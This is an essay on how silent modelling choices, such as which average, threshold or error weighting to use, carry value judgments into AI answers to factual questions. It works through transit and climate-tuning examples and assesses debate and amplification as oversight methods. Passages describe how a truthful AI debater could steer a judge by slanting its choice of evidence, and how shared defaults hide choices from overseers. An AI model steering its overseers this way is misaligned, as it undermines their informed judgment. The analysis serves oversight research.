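# Value judgments in the modelling and category choices behind AI answers to factual questions

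## Background: how an empirical question can contain a value judgment

Most practical decisions mix questions of fact with questions of value. A town considering closing a street to cars needs to know how the closure would affect traffic and accidents, and to decide how much it cares about each. Observation and calculation can help predict these effects, but they do not settle how much each effect should matter. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, draws the usual conclusion that nobody can work out what people ought to do just by studying the facts, including what people already do or believe.

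That distinction suggests a division of labour in which advanced AI systems answer the empirical questions and people decide what they want. A *factual subquestion* is an empirical question that someone gives an AI system to answer as part of a larger decision. Such a question rarely specifies everything needed to answer it. Somebody has to decide whether "accidents" includes a cyclist's grazed knee, and whether to include the neighbouring streets that take the diverted cars. Each of these is an *upstream choice*, meaning a choice about measures, categories, data or models that is made before the calculation and affects its result. An upstream choice is a *silent choice* if the report to the town's officials does not state it.

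### Why hand over the facts at all

The case for doing so begins with tasks "beyond human scale", which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates with making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. One person can neither do this work nor take in enough of it to judge whether an AI system did it well. Waiting for the outcome is possible but slow, and an automatic check isn't always available because many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out. Yet someone who could never audit a ten-year employment forecast can still say whether lower inflation is worth some extra unemployment.

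Research on *scalable oversight* looks for ways that people or weaker AI systems can, with limited effort, supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) says this supervision has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

One proposal is *iterated amplification*. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of an AI system answer those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system to produce the combined answer by itself, and copies of the improved system help with harder questions. The only standard for a good answer is how the person combines the parts, which, Christiano and colleagues write, "usually involves both facts and value judgments".

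*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method called *debate*. Two AI systems offer answers to a question and take turns making short statements, then a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller doesn't need to know anything about passport offices beforehand, but does bring a preference between Alaska and Bali.

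Neither method is established practice. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single AI adviser, when the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that debate might not scale to superhuman systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

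Debate also has a gap that better debaters alone would not close. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but a choice between two defensible ways of counting accidents is not a lie. If neither debater gains by raising that choice, the judge will not hear about it.

### Four kinds of upstream choice

*Operationalization* is the choice of a measurable quantity to stand for a concept. Parents who want to know which of two schools teaches better may compare average exam marks, or how much pupils' marks rose between entry and leaving. A school that admits well-prepared children will do well on average marks even if it teaches badly.

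*Idealization* is a deliberate simplification in a model. For example, a phone's map might estimate an eleven-minute walk to the station by using one walking speed for everybody. This is harmless for most users, but it could make someone with a bad hip miss their train.

*Tuning* means adjusting uncertain parameters of a model until its output matches chosen observations. Suppose a household forecasts its heating bills with a spreadsheet but does not know how fast the house loses heat. It can try different heat-loss rates until the spreadsheet reproduces last year's bills. If no single rate fits every month, the household has to choose between matching January's bill, which is large enough to strain the budget, and matching the yearly total.

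Setting the threshold for calling a claim true also involves a value judgment. A sensitive smoke alarm goes off for burnt toast, while a less sensitive one avoids that false alarm but warns later, or not at all, when the kitchen is on fire. The physics of smoke does not determine how sensitive the alarm should be, so the manufacturer has to weigh false alarms against late or missed warnings.

### The argument from inductive risk

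Philosophers were the first to press the point about thresholds. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work as scientists, although no evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be. For example, people demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner set aside easier arguments, such as that scientists use values to choose which problem to study, because a critic can reply that such choices come before the science starts.

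The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, with the harm that follows from each, *inductive risk*. He cautioned that values enter only in deciding how much evidence to require, and that wanting a conclusion to be true is not evidence for it.

Even with these limits, the argument threatens the *value-free ideal*, the view that ethical and social values should play no part in the core reasoning of science, such as weighing evidence. The ideal's defenders have a democratic motive as well as a scientific one. Majszak explains in *Beyond values* that they worry a few experts will end up setting goals that elected institutions should set, if the experts' own values shape their findings. The same worry applies to an AI system that answers a government's factual questions. Brown, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University and a critic of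 the ideal, describes a near consensus that it is untenable. It still has defenders, though, and one old reply to Rudner is that scientists need only state probabilities and let others decide whether to accept a hypothesis.

Rudner had located the value judgment at the end of research, when someone accepts or rejects a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argued that value judgments also enter earlier, because choosing a method, describing the data and interpreting them carry the same risk of error. Douglas's examples come from studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in laboratory rats.

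A value judgment can enter first through the choice of method. Toxicologists who compare dosed animals with undosed ones must set a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference must be before they treat it as real. A stricter level produces fewer false positives, in which a harmless dose looks harmful, but more false negatives, in which a harmful dose looks harmless. False positives lead to needless costs for industry, while false negatives lead to public health damage. Only a better experiment reduces both kinds of error, and a single two-year study with 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

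Value judgments can also enter the data. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a cancer study that became central to the regulation of dioxins. Pathologists reread its slides of rat liver in 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990, at the request of the paper industry. The tumour counts changed even though the slides were the same. The seven members of the 1990 panel had a new classification system meant to make the categories clearer, but they still disagreed and resorted to majority votes. A pathologist will tend to understate the danger by calling every borderline growth benign, or overstate it by calling them all malignant. Hiding the doses from the pathologists could not fully remove the problem, because the two higher doses left visible signs of liver poisoning on the slides.

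A regulator who reads the final tumour count sees none of this. Douglas rejects the suggestion that scientists should supply the facts and let the users of science weigh the consequences, because users cannot weigh risks they never see.

### How sure is sure enough

When somebody can put numbers on the two errors, the threshold follows by arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, c_FP the cost of wrongly accepting it, and c_FN the cost of wrongly rejecting it. Whoever accepts the claim is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × c_FP. Whoever rejects it is wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × c_FN. Accepting is the cheaper course when

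(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

which rearranges to

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

With costs of 9 for wrong acceptance and 1 for wrong rejection, the threshold is 0.9. A claim with a probability of 0.8 then fails: accepting it has an expected cost of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and rejecting it 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Equal costs bring the threshold down to 0.5. Only the ratio matters, so 90 and 10 give the same result as 9 and 1. (A significance level is not itself a value of p. It fixes how often a test raises a false alarm when there is no effect. But choosing it trades off the same two errors.)

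The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad one error is taken to be relative to the other. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, gives the example of a man who would agree to a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20 per cent or more. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, whether or not he has ever thought of it that way. Another man could reasonably differ. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that the ratio is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. A program that turns probabilities into yes or no at a fixed cut-off therefore implies such a ratio, even if nobody chose one.

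People can, however, choose the ratio openly. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, nearly 30 per cent of which never reach a patient. The system estimates the probability that a patient on the official list will accept a given kidney within the first 100 offers. If that is unlikely, the organisation placing the kidney can offer it out of sequence, which may save the organ but passes over patients with higher priority. The researchers treat skipping the queue needlessly as half as bad as risking the kidney's loss. Wrongly accepting the claim that the kidney will find a taker in the ordinary way therefore has a weight of 1, and wrongly rejecting it has a weight of 0.5, so the threshold for accepting it is a probability of 1/1.5, or two thirds. Anyone who wants to give more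 weight to fairness to the queue can see that 0.5 is the number to raise. With equal weights, the threshold would drop to one half, and fewer kidneys would leave the queue. The ratio does not explain why the cut-off for an early acceptance should be 100 offers rather than 50, and that choice also affects which kidneys go where.

An AI system should recognise when it lacks the ratio between the costs of the two errors. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this on six small language models in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. In one problem, a student may drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile when the probability of dropout exceeds about 0.09. In half of the test items, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details, such as how many minutes the support takes. When asked for a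 short direct answer, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11 to 43 per cent of items. Further training raised the figure to at least 93 per cent for five of the six models. Training therefore seems able to correct the failure, at least where the missing item is one of two known quantities, a more obvious gap than an undefined word such as "accident".

### Unforced choices and value-laden ones

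An *unforced choice* is an upstream choice that evidence and logic leave open between two or more defensible options. A *value-laden choice* is an unforced choice whose options differ in ways that matter ethically or socially, for instance in who would be harmed by an error. Two statisticians may use different respectable methods to fill in missing ages in a survey and get averages of 41.2 and 41.4 years. Their choice of method was unforced, but it was value-laden only if the 0.2-year difference matters ethically or socially.

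In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward distinguishes four of the ways philosophers have used "value-laden". Values may justify a choice, motivate the person who makes it, causally influence it, or be the goods that it affects. The definition just given is closest to the last. Ward illustrates this sense with a team of meteorologists whose model of storm surges guides evacuation orders along a crowded coast. Choices that alter the model's output affect human lives, even if the team is thinking only about the weather. Some philosophers have argued that a scientist who faces an unforced choice could always pick at random and so keep values out. Ward grants that this may keep values out of the scientist's motives, but the choice would still affect the people on the coast.

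If two analysts or two AI systems reach different answers from the same data by defensible methods, at least one choice was open. The difference alone does not show that values settled that choice. Majszak argues that climate scientists also settle open questions by tacit knowledge and intuition. Establishing whether the choice left anyone better or worse off also requires more than the difference in answers. One has to trace the consequences of each option, as Douglas does with the liver slides. The 1990 reading lowered the estimate of risk, and Maine relaxed its regulation.

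Those pathologists had a written classification and still had to vote, so rules set in advance had not removed the choice, and a reader could not have learned of it from the tumour count alone. The kidney researchers stated their cost ratio as a number that anyone can read and dispute. We can therefore ask of any upstream choice inside an AI system's answer whether people could have fixed it beforehand and whether a reader would have seen it.

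## Comparing two transit systems: choices inside questions handed to AI

Christiano and colleagues illustrate iterated amplification with a city that wants to know which of two public transit designs is better. Human judgments of such designs may be far from the best possible, and each new result from a real transit system takes about ten years. The researchers therefore split the comparison into subquestions about how useful each design is, what it would cost and what could go wrong.

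Usefulness covers the needs of particular routes and groups of riders, the likely number of passengers, and general performance, such as how often the system breaks down. Cost covers construction and maintenance, but also disruption and the effect on the landscape.

Christiano and colleagues think the value judgments come in when somebody combines the answers and has to decide how to quantify and compare the benefits, and which kinds of risk are acceptable. They hope the AI system will learn these judgments as it learns to make sophisticated decisions, and will eventually help combine the answers. A very capable system might even choose the subquestions.

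Their list also includes an obvious value question. Under cost, they include the trade-off between spending now and spending later, which depends on what people want because it requires someone to "evaluate our intrinsic time preferences". Another item, "Compare average speeds and waiting times", seems to need only timetables and passenger counts. A city would readily hand this sort of factual subquestion to an AI.

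### Which design has the shorter wait

Suppose the city has just two routes, a busy one with 9,000 riders a day and a quiet one with 1,000. Under Design 1, riders wait 4 minutes on the busy route and 30 on the quiet one. Under Design 2, they wait 8 minutes and 12 minutes. The average wait per rider is then

Design 1: (9,000 × 4 + 1,000 × 30) / 10,000 = 6.6 minutes

Design 2: (9,000 × 8 + 1,000 × 12) / 10,000 = 8.4 minutes.

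Averaging over the routes instead gives (4 + 30) / 2 = 17 minutes for Design 1 and (8 + 12) / 2 = 10 minutes for Design 2. A transit agency might also prefer to count the riders who board within some acceptable time.

| Measure of waiting | Design 1 | Design 2 | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average per rider | 6.6 min | 8.4 min | Design 1 |
| Average per route | 17 min | 10 min | Design 2 |
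| Riders who wait at most 5 minutes | 90% | 0% | Design 1 |
| Riders who wait at most 15 minutes | 90% | 100% | Design 2 |

Every figure in the table is true, and which design comes out ahead depends on the definition used. An AI system that reports average waits of 6.6 and 8.4 minutes has made no mistake. But an official who reads only those two numbers will prefer Design 1 without learning that a thousand people would wait half an hour.

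The acceptable time is equally open to choice. Any cut-off from 4 minutes to just under 8 favours Design 1. From 8 to just under 12 minutes, the designs tie at 90 per cent each, and from 12 to just under 30, Design 2 is ahead.

Switching from Design 1 to Design 2 adds 4 minutes for each of 9,000 people, or 36,000 minutes in all, and saves 1,000 people 18 minutes each, or 18,000 minutes. If every minute counts the same, Design 1 is better. Design 2 becomes better once a minute on the quiet route counts more than twice as much as a minute on the busy one. The average per route gives the 1,000 people the same total weight as the 9,000, so each rider on the quiet route counts nine times as much, well above that threshold. Like the cut-off for a biopsy, the measure implies a ratio whether or not anyone chose it.

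Two planners could disagree about the right ratio without either making a factual error. One could argue that the last ten minutes of a half-hour wait are worse than the first ten, or that people on the quiet route have no car and no other bus. The other could answer that every minute of waiting should count the same. The choice of measure is therefore unforced, and it is value-laden because it affects who waits at a bus stop and for how long.

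Even a per-rider average requires someone to decide which riders to count. If half the people on the quiet route give up because the bus takes 30 minutes to come, the average under Design 1 falls from 6.6 minutes to 5.4, so the design scores better because 500 people stopped riding. Counting everyone who would like to travel avoids this, but it requires forecasting what they would do, which involves further upstream choices.

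Transit agencies face the same problem with real trains. Levine and colleagues describe the main performance measure at New York City Transit, called wait assessment, as the percentage of gaps between trains that are no longer than 125 per cent of the scheduled gap. Where a train is due every four minutes, any gap of more than five minutes fails. Mobility Lab objects that this measure counts a six-minute gap in the Bronx at 6 a.m. the same as a 15-minute gap at Grand Central in the rush hour, which affects far more people. It describes a proposed alternative, "excess wait time", which records the delay to riders in minutes. Both sides appeal to the passenger's point of view, and Levine and colleagues present wait assessment as part of an effort to capture it better.

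The agency may also have a stake in the definition. Jarrett Walker, a transit consultant, predicts in Human Transit's *Beyond “On-Time Performance”* that weighting punctuality by the number of riders would almost certainly lower the reported score.

### What an AI system learns from a figure

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, state that developers cannot cleanly separate facts from values when they build machine-learning models. For example, a fairness rule that refers to gender needs a model that can recognise gender. They cite a finding that several commercial classifiers got gender wrong for 1 per cent of white men but for up to 34 per cent of black women. A rule meant to be fair can therefore treat people unfairly because the model gets a fact wrong.

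In the transit example, by contrast, even a correct factual answer depends on a judgment about whose time matters. The same problem arises with the classifiers if someone asks for a single error rate. With nine white men for every black woman in the test, error rates of 1 per cent for the men and 34 per cent for the women average 4.3 per cent if each person counts equally, or 17.5 per cent if each group does.

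None of this refutes iterated amplification, which does not require a clean separation. But what the AI system learns about values depends on what people knew when they combined the answers. Suppose the official sees only "6.6 against 8.4" and picks Design 1. The system then learns to favour designs like Design 1, as if the official had decided that long waits on quiet routes deserve no extra weight, even though the official never considered the matter.

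The choice then becomes harder to find. Christiano and colleagues explain that the breakdown into subquestions serves only to produce training examples, and that the trained system will generally not follow the same steps. During training, a suspicious official could at least look up the answer about waiting times and ask what sort of average it was. Afterwards the system may simply answer that Design 1 is better. (Their own experiments do not test any of this. They used five computational puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a fixed program took the person's place.)

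A later proposal also gives the AI system control of the list. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) want to train a planning model to split a hard task into parts simple enough for a human-level AI system to solve and judge. They assume that if each part accords with human values, the whole will tend to as well, but they give an example of how this could fail. An assistant booking a restaurant for a group of friends can ask for preferences, find the overlap and book a table. Each step is acceptable, but if the assistant books before finding the overlap, the group ends up with a table at every restaurant anyone likes.

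The choice of how to measure waiting times would cause trouble even with the steps in the right order. The planning model would write one part as either "find the average wait per rider" or "find the share of riders who wait more than 15 minutes", and a judge who saw only that part would have no reason to reject either version. Mai and colleagues suggest also showing the judge a summary of the complete solution. That would help here if the summary stated which measure was used and that another measure reverses the result.

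### Debate as a way to expose the choice

Debate can give an AI system a reason to mention the other measure. If one system argues for Design 1 and another for Design 2, with an official as the judge, the first can report average waits of 6.6 minutes for Design 1 and 8.4 for Design 2. These figures are correct, but the second system can reply that they are averages per rider, that a thousand people would wait half an hour under Design 1, and that the average wait per route is 17 minutes under Design 1 and 10 under Design 2. This reply is true and useful, which is what Irving and colleagues ask judges to reward. The official then knows about both measures and has to choose between them.

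A debater could also argue that nobody can answer the question until the official picks a measure. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can defend doing so. The defence is easy here, because the other side would have to show that one design does better on every reasonable measure, and neither does.

The rules of the debate affect whether a debater can make such a reply. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes trials with human debaters and judges, many of them about physics problems. Dishonest debaters sometimes made claims that were each correct but misleading together. Each round then focused on a single claim, so the honest debater had no chance to object to the overall impression. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question that debaters can always turn to: given everything said in this round, which answer is better? The advocate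 of Design 2 could use it to grant that 6.6 is correct and explain why that figure should not decide the answer.

They also introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguous words. The format saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy, which has not seen the argument since, what it meant. A debater that uses "average" to mean an average over riders in one round and over routes in the next therefore risks being caught. The copy's answer makes the choice of average explicit, but it does not settle which one the official should prefer.

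The debaters can't settle that by checking each other's sums either. Irving and colleagues note that a debate follows one line of evidence at a time, while many judgments combine several. They propose that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, and they are confident that this works when the parts combine by something as simple as addition. An opponent would catch a false total of rider-minutes, but the two planners disagree about whether to add up minutes across riders at all.

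The remedy may fail altogether if the debaters share a default. Suppose the city holds a debate only on which design has the shorter average wait, and both systems take "average" to mean per rider. Irving and colleagues allow debaters to give the same answer, so both would say Design 1, and the official would see agreement on a point that should have been debated.

Such a shared default is plausible, because Irving and colleagues propose running both debaters on the same model weights to keep them evenly matched. They worry about premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not, but they are thinking of a judge who holds on to a false belief, and an official who rejected the average per rider would not be making a mistake.

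Indirect evidence suggests that debaters from different companies may not do much better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard's questions, when two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by older OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions with known outcomes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. One suggested explanation is that the companies train on much of the same internet text, with the same ways of framing a subject. Both papers measure mistakes, though, and taking "average" to mean per rider is not a mistake. Neither measures how often models choose the same definition when several are defensible.

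Training could also gradually remove a shared default. If one debater happens to mention the average per route and wins, training will make it more likely to look for alternative measures next time, and its opponent will have to learn to answer them. This works only if judges reward the objection instead of dismissing it as a quibble, and if the debaters start with different answers or one of them can win by challenging an answer they share.

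Once the choice reaches the official, the way it is presented may still sway the decision. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. They told the debaters not to invent facts, then had one side's arguments rewritten, for example to add jargon, length or logical fallacies. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. The effect might be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges.

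The order of speaking also mattered. People identified the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. This result may not carry over to the choice between two averages, which has no right answer as a detective story does. If it does carry over, the measure that the official hears first has an advantage unrelated to the transit systems. Irving and colleagues suggest holding each debate twice with the order reversed, which would double the reading.

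### What a truthful debate can still steer

A debate can also reach the correct verdict while influencing the judge on some other matter. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* examines this with a mathematical model, not an experiment. In the model, a debater supports its claim with a long series of reports, and a cross-examiner can challenge any report that strays too far from the truth, but small deviations get through. The debater can therefore slant each report slightly in one direction while barely affecting its chance of winning. Over many rounds, the transcript accumulates a good deal of information about something the judge never asked about.

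The researchers give the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater proves that it is, but selects evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The verdict on safety is correct, but the city council also forms a view about who is to blame. The model measures how much a reader could infer from the transcript, so it does not show that a real judge would be persuaded or that today's AI systems behave this way.

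An AI system has the same freedom in the transit debate. It could answer the question about waiting times correctly, using accurate examples, but take them all from the busy route, such as a nurse who gets to work on time or a crowded platform that clears sooner. Officials who later discussed fares or night services might then think of the busy route's riders and hardly consider the others.

The researchers propose a partial remedy, which lets the cross-examiner challenge a series of reports that all lean the same way, even if each would pass by itself. In the model this catches consistent leaning, though it requires the judge to check more. But a lean can be measured only against a correct value. The chance that a cable will snap has a correct value, at least in principle, but the mixture of examples from the two routes does not, so the test would have nothing to compare the debater's selection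 with.

### Asking for every figure, or defining the measure first

A defender of the division of labour can reply that the official asked a poor question. "Which design has the shorter wait?" is vague, and a careful official would ask for all the figures. This works completely in the example, because there are only four waiting times and two passenger counts. Anyone who reads them can see that Design 2 makes the wait 4 minutes longer for each of 9,000 people and 18 minutes shorter for each of 1,000. The AI system supplies the numbers and the official decides whether the trade-off is worth it, so no value judgment stays hidden in an average.

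A real city has hundreds of routes, with waits that differ by hour and season. Nobody can take in all those figures, which was the reason for using an AI system. The AI has to condense them, and every way of condensing them is a measure. The choices also multiply. Under usefulness and cost alone, Christiano and colleagues list 17 items at the lowest level. If only ten of them allowed two defensible definitions each, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the comparison.

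The other defence is to define the measure before asking, and public agencies already do something like it. Human Transit's *Basics* describes how transit agencies divide their service between attracting as many riders as possible and covering areas where few people ride. An agency might devote 60 per cent to ridership and 40 per cent to coverage. No technically correct split exists, and the choice depends on the community's values. Streetsblog's *Jarrett Walker empty buses serve a purpose* (2013) reports that Reno, Nevada, chose an 80-20 split, the most lopsided Walker had seen. Walker never recommends a number, and told the site, "I'm very suspicious whenever something that is presented as technical analysis contains value judgments."

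If people choose the measure before they see the results, they also can't pick one because it favours a design they already like. Their decision leaves an AI system far fewer choices to make, since an instruction to compare the average weekday wait per current rider, measured from arrival at the stop, rules out most of the alternatives in the example.

But officials can settle only the choices they have thought of. Reno's split, for example, does not determine whether one bus a day counts as coverage. Written rules can be far more detailed, as they are in cancer risk assessment, but an AI agent may still have to fill in whatever they omit.

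A fixed measure can also go wrong once designers aim for it. Christiano and colleagues warn that pursuing a stand-in for a goal too aggressively can defeat the goal. The city might announce that it will judge designs by the share of riders who wait at most 15 minutes. A third design, with 15-minute waits on both routes, would then score 100 per cent and tie with Design 2, although every rider would wait longer than under that design.

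The two defences work better together than separately. The official can define a measure and ask the AI system which other reasonable definitions would change the winner. Often none will. For example, if Design 2 had waits of 3 and 12 minutes, it would be quicker than Design 1 on both routes, and no way of weighting the riders could reverse that. The official could then leave the definition alone and spend time on the choices that matter. The weak point is that the AI system would draw up the list of reasonable definitions and could leave one out. In a debate over whether the list is complete, an opponent could win by naming a missing definition and showing that it changes the result.

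## Climate model tuning: choosing which errors to accept

Anyone with the four waiting times from the transit example can check that the choice of average decides the winner. How much rain a farming region will get in 2070 is also a factual subquestion, but the answer comes from a climate model that several teams built over many years, so the choices that affect it are harder to find. Modellers make many of these choices during tuning.

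### How modellers tune a climate model

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into cells, typically 25 to 300 kilometres wide, and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, water and heat move between them. Most clouds are much smaller than a cell, so modellers represent them with a *parameterization*, a formula that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a cell from averages such as its humidity and temperature. These formulas contain parameters, such as how fast ice crystals fall, and neither theory nor observation determines their best values precisely.

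*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) describes how modellers choose parameter values. They pick the observations the model should reproduce, and give each uncertain parameter a starting value and, ideally, a plausible range. Then they run the model, compare its climate with the observations, change the parameters that are both uncertain and influential, and run it again. They may tune individual formulas first, then the atmosphere and the ocean separately, and finally the whole model.

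Nearly all modellers want their model's energy budget to balance. The Earth receives about 340 watts of sunlight per square metre and returns nearly all of it to space as reflected light or heat. The remainder, about half a watt, warms the oceans. An error of one watt in this balance typically shifts a model's average temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, give or take several watts, so modellers have room to correct the balance by adjusting them. If ice crystals fall faster, for instance, fewer ice clouds remain, and the planet absorbs more sunlight but also loses more heat. Hourdin and colleagues reproduce a diagram from Mauritsen and colleagues' *Tuning the Climate of a Global Model* (2012) that marks eight such cloud parameters in one German model.

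In 2014 Hourdin and colleagues surveyed 23 modelling centres, and 22 reported adjusting parameters to get the model properties they wanted. The survey covered 26 possible tuning targets. Of the centres, 70 per cent called the energy balance decisive, and 26 per cent called the global average surface temperature decisive. About 65 per cent frequently adjusted the formulas for cloud droplets and ice crystals, and 52 per cent frequently adjusted those for convection. Every centre thought tuning was at least somewhat justified, though all of them were attending a meeting on tuning.

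Beyond the energy balance, modelling groups have different priorities. A group that concentrates on European climate may care most about the heat that the North Atlantic carries, while another cares more about the tropics. Outsiders often could not tell what a group had prioritised, because the rules of CMIP5, an international comparison of climate models, did not require centres to document their tuning. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers may regard tuning as tinkering that doesn't belong in a scientific paper, or worry that describing it would help people who dispute climate projections. Hourdin and colleagues asked centres to document it in the next round.

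### Weighing one error against another

Improving one target often worsens another. A modeller who makes tropical rainfall vary more realistically within a season, for example, often gets a less realistic average climate. Suppose a team has only temperature and rainfall to match and has found two candidate settings. Setting A has a scaled error of 0.5 in temperature and 2.0 in rainfall. Setting B has 1.5 in temperature and 1.0 in rainfall. The team can rank them with the score

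J = Σ wᵢ × eᵢ²,

where eᵢ is the scaled error for target i and wᵢ is that target's weight. (Scaling means dividing each error by a chosen unit, since nobody can add degrees to millimetres.) The lower score wins. With equal weights,

A: 0.5² + 2.0² = 4.25

B: 1.5² + 1.0² = 3.25,

so B is better. With a weight of 4 on temperature,

A: 4 × 0.5² + 2.0² = 5

B: 4 × 1.5² + 1.0² = 10,

and A is better. The order reverses once temperature has more than 1.5 times the weight of rainfall.

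Using equal weights is itself a value judgment, because their effect depends on the units. If the team measures temperature errors in a unit half as large, each scaled temperature error doubles and its square quadruples, which has the same effect as giving temperature a weight of 4. Squaring the errors is also a choice. It penalises one large error more than two middling ones with the same sum, which counts against A.

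| Way of scoring | Setting A | Setting B | Better setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4.25 | 3.25 | B |
| Weight of 4 on temperature | 5 | 10 | A |
| Equal weights, temperature unit halved | 5 | 10 | A |
| Equal weights, errors not squared | 2.5 | 2.5 | Tie |

A better model might remove the need to choose between A and B. A setting with errors of 0.4 and 0.9, for example, would beat both whatever the weights. But better physics does not always improve the scores at first, because the old parameter values may have compensated for the fault that the modellers repaired.

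Physicists who simulate particle collisions have the same difficulty. They weight the data so that the most precise measurements don't dominate the fit, and *The Monte Carlo Ecosystem in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes long-standing concern that people set such weights by eye.

### Tuning a model to match recorded warming

The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg tuned its MPI-ESM1.2 model to match the warming measured since the nineteenth century. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) explains why. After the team corrected several programming errors in the part of the model that simulates the atmosphere, it found that the model's *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, had risen from 3.5°C to about 7°C. In the corrected version, low tropical clouds that reflect sunlight disappeared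 quickly as the climate warmed. The previous version had already shown more twentieth-century warming than actually occurred, and the new one was bound to do worse.

The team did not want to restore the errors, so it set out to lower the sensitivity to about 3°C. At one stage it discussed rejecting any version above 4°C, and Mauritsen and Roeckner suppose that it would also have rejected one below 2°C. The team based the 3°C target on its experience as of 2014 and, as Mauritsen and Roeckner acknowledge, not on any elaborate calculation.

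Measuring sensitivity in the full model takes weeks or months, because the simulated ocean has to settle first. The team therefore ran the atmosphere alone for ten simulated years with observed sea temperatures, and for another ten with the sea 4°C warmer. Comparing the two runs gave λ, the extra energy that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. The new sensitivity was then roughly

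3.5°C × (λ in the old version / λ in the new version).

Since λ had halved, the estimate was 3.5 × 2 = 7°C. Both runs finished overnight, so the team could soon see how each cloud change affected sensitivity.

The team removed most of the excess by making shallow clouds mix with the surrounding air ten times faster. But the sensitivity later climbed back to 4.8°C, and when the team lowered it again, the model's sea ice was too thin and too little rain fell on tropical land. Raising one humidity parameter was almost the only way to get more rain there, but it also raised the sensitivity. The team looked for a compromise among the three problems until it found another cloud setting that helped. The finished model has a sensitivity of about 2.8°C and reproduces the recorded warming very well.

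That match is weak evidence that 2.8°C is correct, because the team chose the sensitivity to get it. But the record is still useful as a test, because a model with the wrong sensitivity can match the total warming and still get the timing wrong. Mauritsen and Roeckner used a much simpler model to estimate what would have happened with a sensitivity of 7°C. With no other change, the result was about 0.5°C more warming than observed. They could cancel the excess by assuming that *aerosols*, the small particles from pollution that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, had a peak cooling effect of about 1.5 watts per square metre instead of 0.65. The total warming was then about right, but the simulated world was too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s.

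A climate model that is too sensitive to carbon dioxide and has too much aerosol cooling can match past temperatures because the two errors offset each other. The same model can exaggerate future warming, since carbon dioxide accumulates while aerosol cooling is unlikely to keep growing as governments cut pollution for health reasons.

Modelling centres disagree about whether to use the record of twentieth-century warming. In the 2014 survey, 35 per cent rated it as very important or decisive in developing their models, and 30 per cent would not consider it. Even a centre that never tunes to the record may use it indirectly. Mauritsen and Roeckner report that their institute long saw no reason to include the effects of aerosols on clouds, because the model simulated past warming reasonably well without them. They also note that earlier collections of models contain fewer very sensitive ones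 than a simple statistical account predicts. Teams may have discarded such models, though there are other possible explanations. If they did, the spread between models understates the uncertainty.

### Where social values could matter

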